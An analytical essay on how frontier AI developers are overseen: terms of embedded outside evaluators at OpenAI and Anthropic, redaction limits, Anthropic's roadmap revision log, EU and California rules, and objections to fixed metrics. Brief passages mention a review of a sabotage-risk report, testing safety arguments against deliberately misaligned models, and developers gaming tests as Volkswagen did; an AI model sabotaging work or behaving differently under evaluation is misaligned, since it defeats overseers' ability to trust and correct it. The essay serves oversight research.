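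In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had pledged the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work with this access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give Apollo's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms.

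| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but may require narrow redactions | May request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | May request redactions of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
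| Evaluator's right to explain limits | May say whether redactions affected its findings | May explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | May list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is not employee-like. It takes no payment for the pilot, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's assessors cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

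In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a company with this much control over an investigation cannot call it independent. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

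The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction for anyone judging a metric. Adding unreleased models to Anthropic's capability index raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, and an evaluator under Transluce's terms could not have published that comparison.

Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but they have not guaranteed that outsiders see the evidence. METR did most of the work for its November assessment before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

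Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If they publish it, other companies can learn which safety practices work, since rivals learn about each other mainly from public documents. Publication also lets scientists who gain less from rapid progress join the argument, and it lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

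This last point matters because evaluators can have conflicts of interest. NPR reports that Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's products as part of a business relationship with the company. METR has disclosed that it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

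Some redactions are reasonable, because the details could help attackers or speed up competitors. As a partial remedy, an outsider can read the full version and assess what the company removed. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, judging, among other things, the scope of the redactions and the stated reasons for them. Readers still cannot draw their own conclusions from the missing evidence, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's claim that the redactions were justified.

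### How a developer revises its promises

A well-written target offers no protection if the developer can quietly drop it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious because the company "simply can't execute". The pledge does not cover goals that Anthropic weakens for other reasons, such as a change of priorities.

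Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, with twelve entries from April to October 2026. Five report completed goals, two add new ones and one corrects a typing error. The other four postpone, loosen or drop something:

- In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for a set of ambitious security experiments from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements.
- In the same month, it decided against a new goal on data retention. It had promised only to set one or announce that it would not.
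- In July, it changed a promise to update the public version of Claude's constitution within 90 days of an internal update. The 90 days now start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, which may be much later. Anthropic described this as a clarification.
- In October, it retired its alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution".

Anthropic reported that it had done most of what the alignment goal required. It had kept the constitution public, used it in its alignment assessments, and included evidence from inside its models in recent system cards. It had also tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. As part of the goal, Anthropic also checked sampled training data and rewards against the constitution, but it stopped doing this routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It is now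 reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

Dropping a check that duplicates another is sensible, but the log doesn't include the check's sample size or the share of planted faults it detected, so readers can't tell how much to trust its clean result. Anthropic could also have kept the old goal until it had a new one. Instead, the only alignment commitment that still has a date is the one about updating the public constitution.

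A clearer target makes revisions easier to judge, as Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards shows. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the February 2026 wording, in which Anthropic promised an internal method that would match or exceed the collective ability of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other.

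The result is impressive, and the system took a day or two, while the bounties took weeks or months. But beating the best single entry is not quite the same as beating all participants together, since several weaker entries may reveal different holes. Anthropic also judged the system's findings more substantial in aggregate, but it had not defined "in aggregate" beforehand. It kept the original wording, so readers can see the difference.

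thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Anthropic can change both the policy and the roadmap at any time, so that both ultimately depend on trust. A public log does not prevent a retreat, but it does make one visible.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models using state-of-the-art methods. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to running valid, reproducible evaluations. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. They must review their safety framework at least once a year and record how and why they changed it, with a date and version number. They send the full framework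 to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside evaluators. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

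Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a particular metric or forbids a weaker target. A developer in California could raise a danger threshold, publish its reasons within 30 days and still comply with this part of the law. These rules are therefore most useful to readers who compare the versions and check whether the reasons are sound.

### Objections

Rules fixed in advance can become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that test environments have to become more realistic as models improve. A developer can address this by fixing the procedure for changing the test as well as the test itself. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks companies that make medical devices that use AI for a plan describing future modifications and how they will validate them. A developer could also let stricter rules take effect immediately and make looser ones wait until after the next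 release. It could then respond to a new danger but couldn't relax a limit for a model that is about to fail the test.

Another objection is that outsiders cannot reproduce results from a secret test. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can weaken public accountability. Publishing retired tasks and letting a second evaluator run the hidden ones reduce the problem, but the public still has to trust at least one of the evaluators, so it makes sense to publish results from a public test too and investigate if the two sets of results diverge.

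Paired measures, hidden tasks and human graders also cost more. If each grader in the sample specification needs ten minutes per report, grading 1,000 reports twice would take 333 hours. Writing 1,000 new tasks at two hours each would take another 2,000. At $50 an hour, the total is about $117,000 per run. A large developer can easily afford that for a release decision, but a small evaluator cannot afford it for dozens of properties. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds a year.

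Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this, and recommend that companies start with those that take the least effort. Counting researchers is relatively easy, while reviewing past oversight to see what it missed takes the most work. No single measure is reliable, but several can make up for each other's weaknesses, and companies can share the most sensitive ones only with auditors or governments. However, adding limits makes it more likely that a good agent fails one of them by chance.

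Urs Gasser and colleagues, whose essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposed expiry dates for evaluations, raise the broadest objection. They argue that replacing worn-out tests treats a systemic problem as a series of local faults. Companies compete on scores, so they will adapt to the next test as they did to the last. Volkswagen's software recognised when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran, so it did not depend on a weakness in one particular test. Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to keep checking whether metrics still measure what they should, to use evaluators with different incentives, and to pay more attention to how systems behave after release.

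They are right that a specification does not change a company's incentives, and that a developer that wants to get around the sample specification will eventually find a way. But their proposal to rely more on procedures than on predetermined numbers is riskier. When xAI replaced its honesty ceiling with an overall judgement, outsiders lost the only part of the promise they could check. An expiring target combines some of both approaches. It gives outsiders a number to test now and requires the developer to show later that the number still measures what it was meant to.
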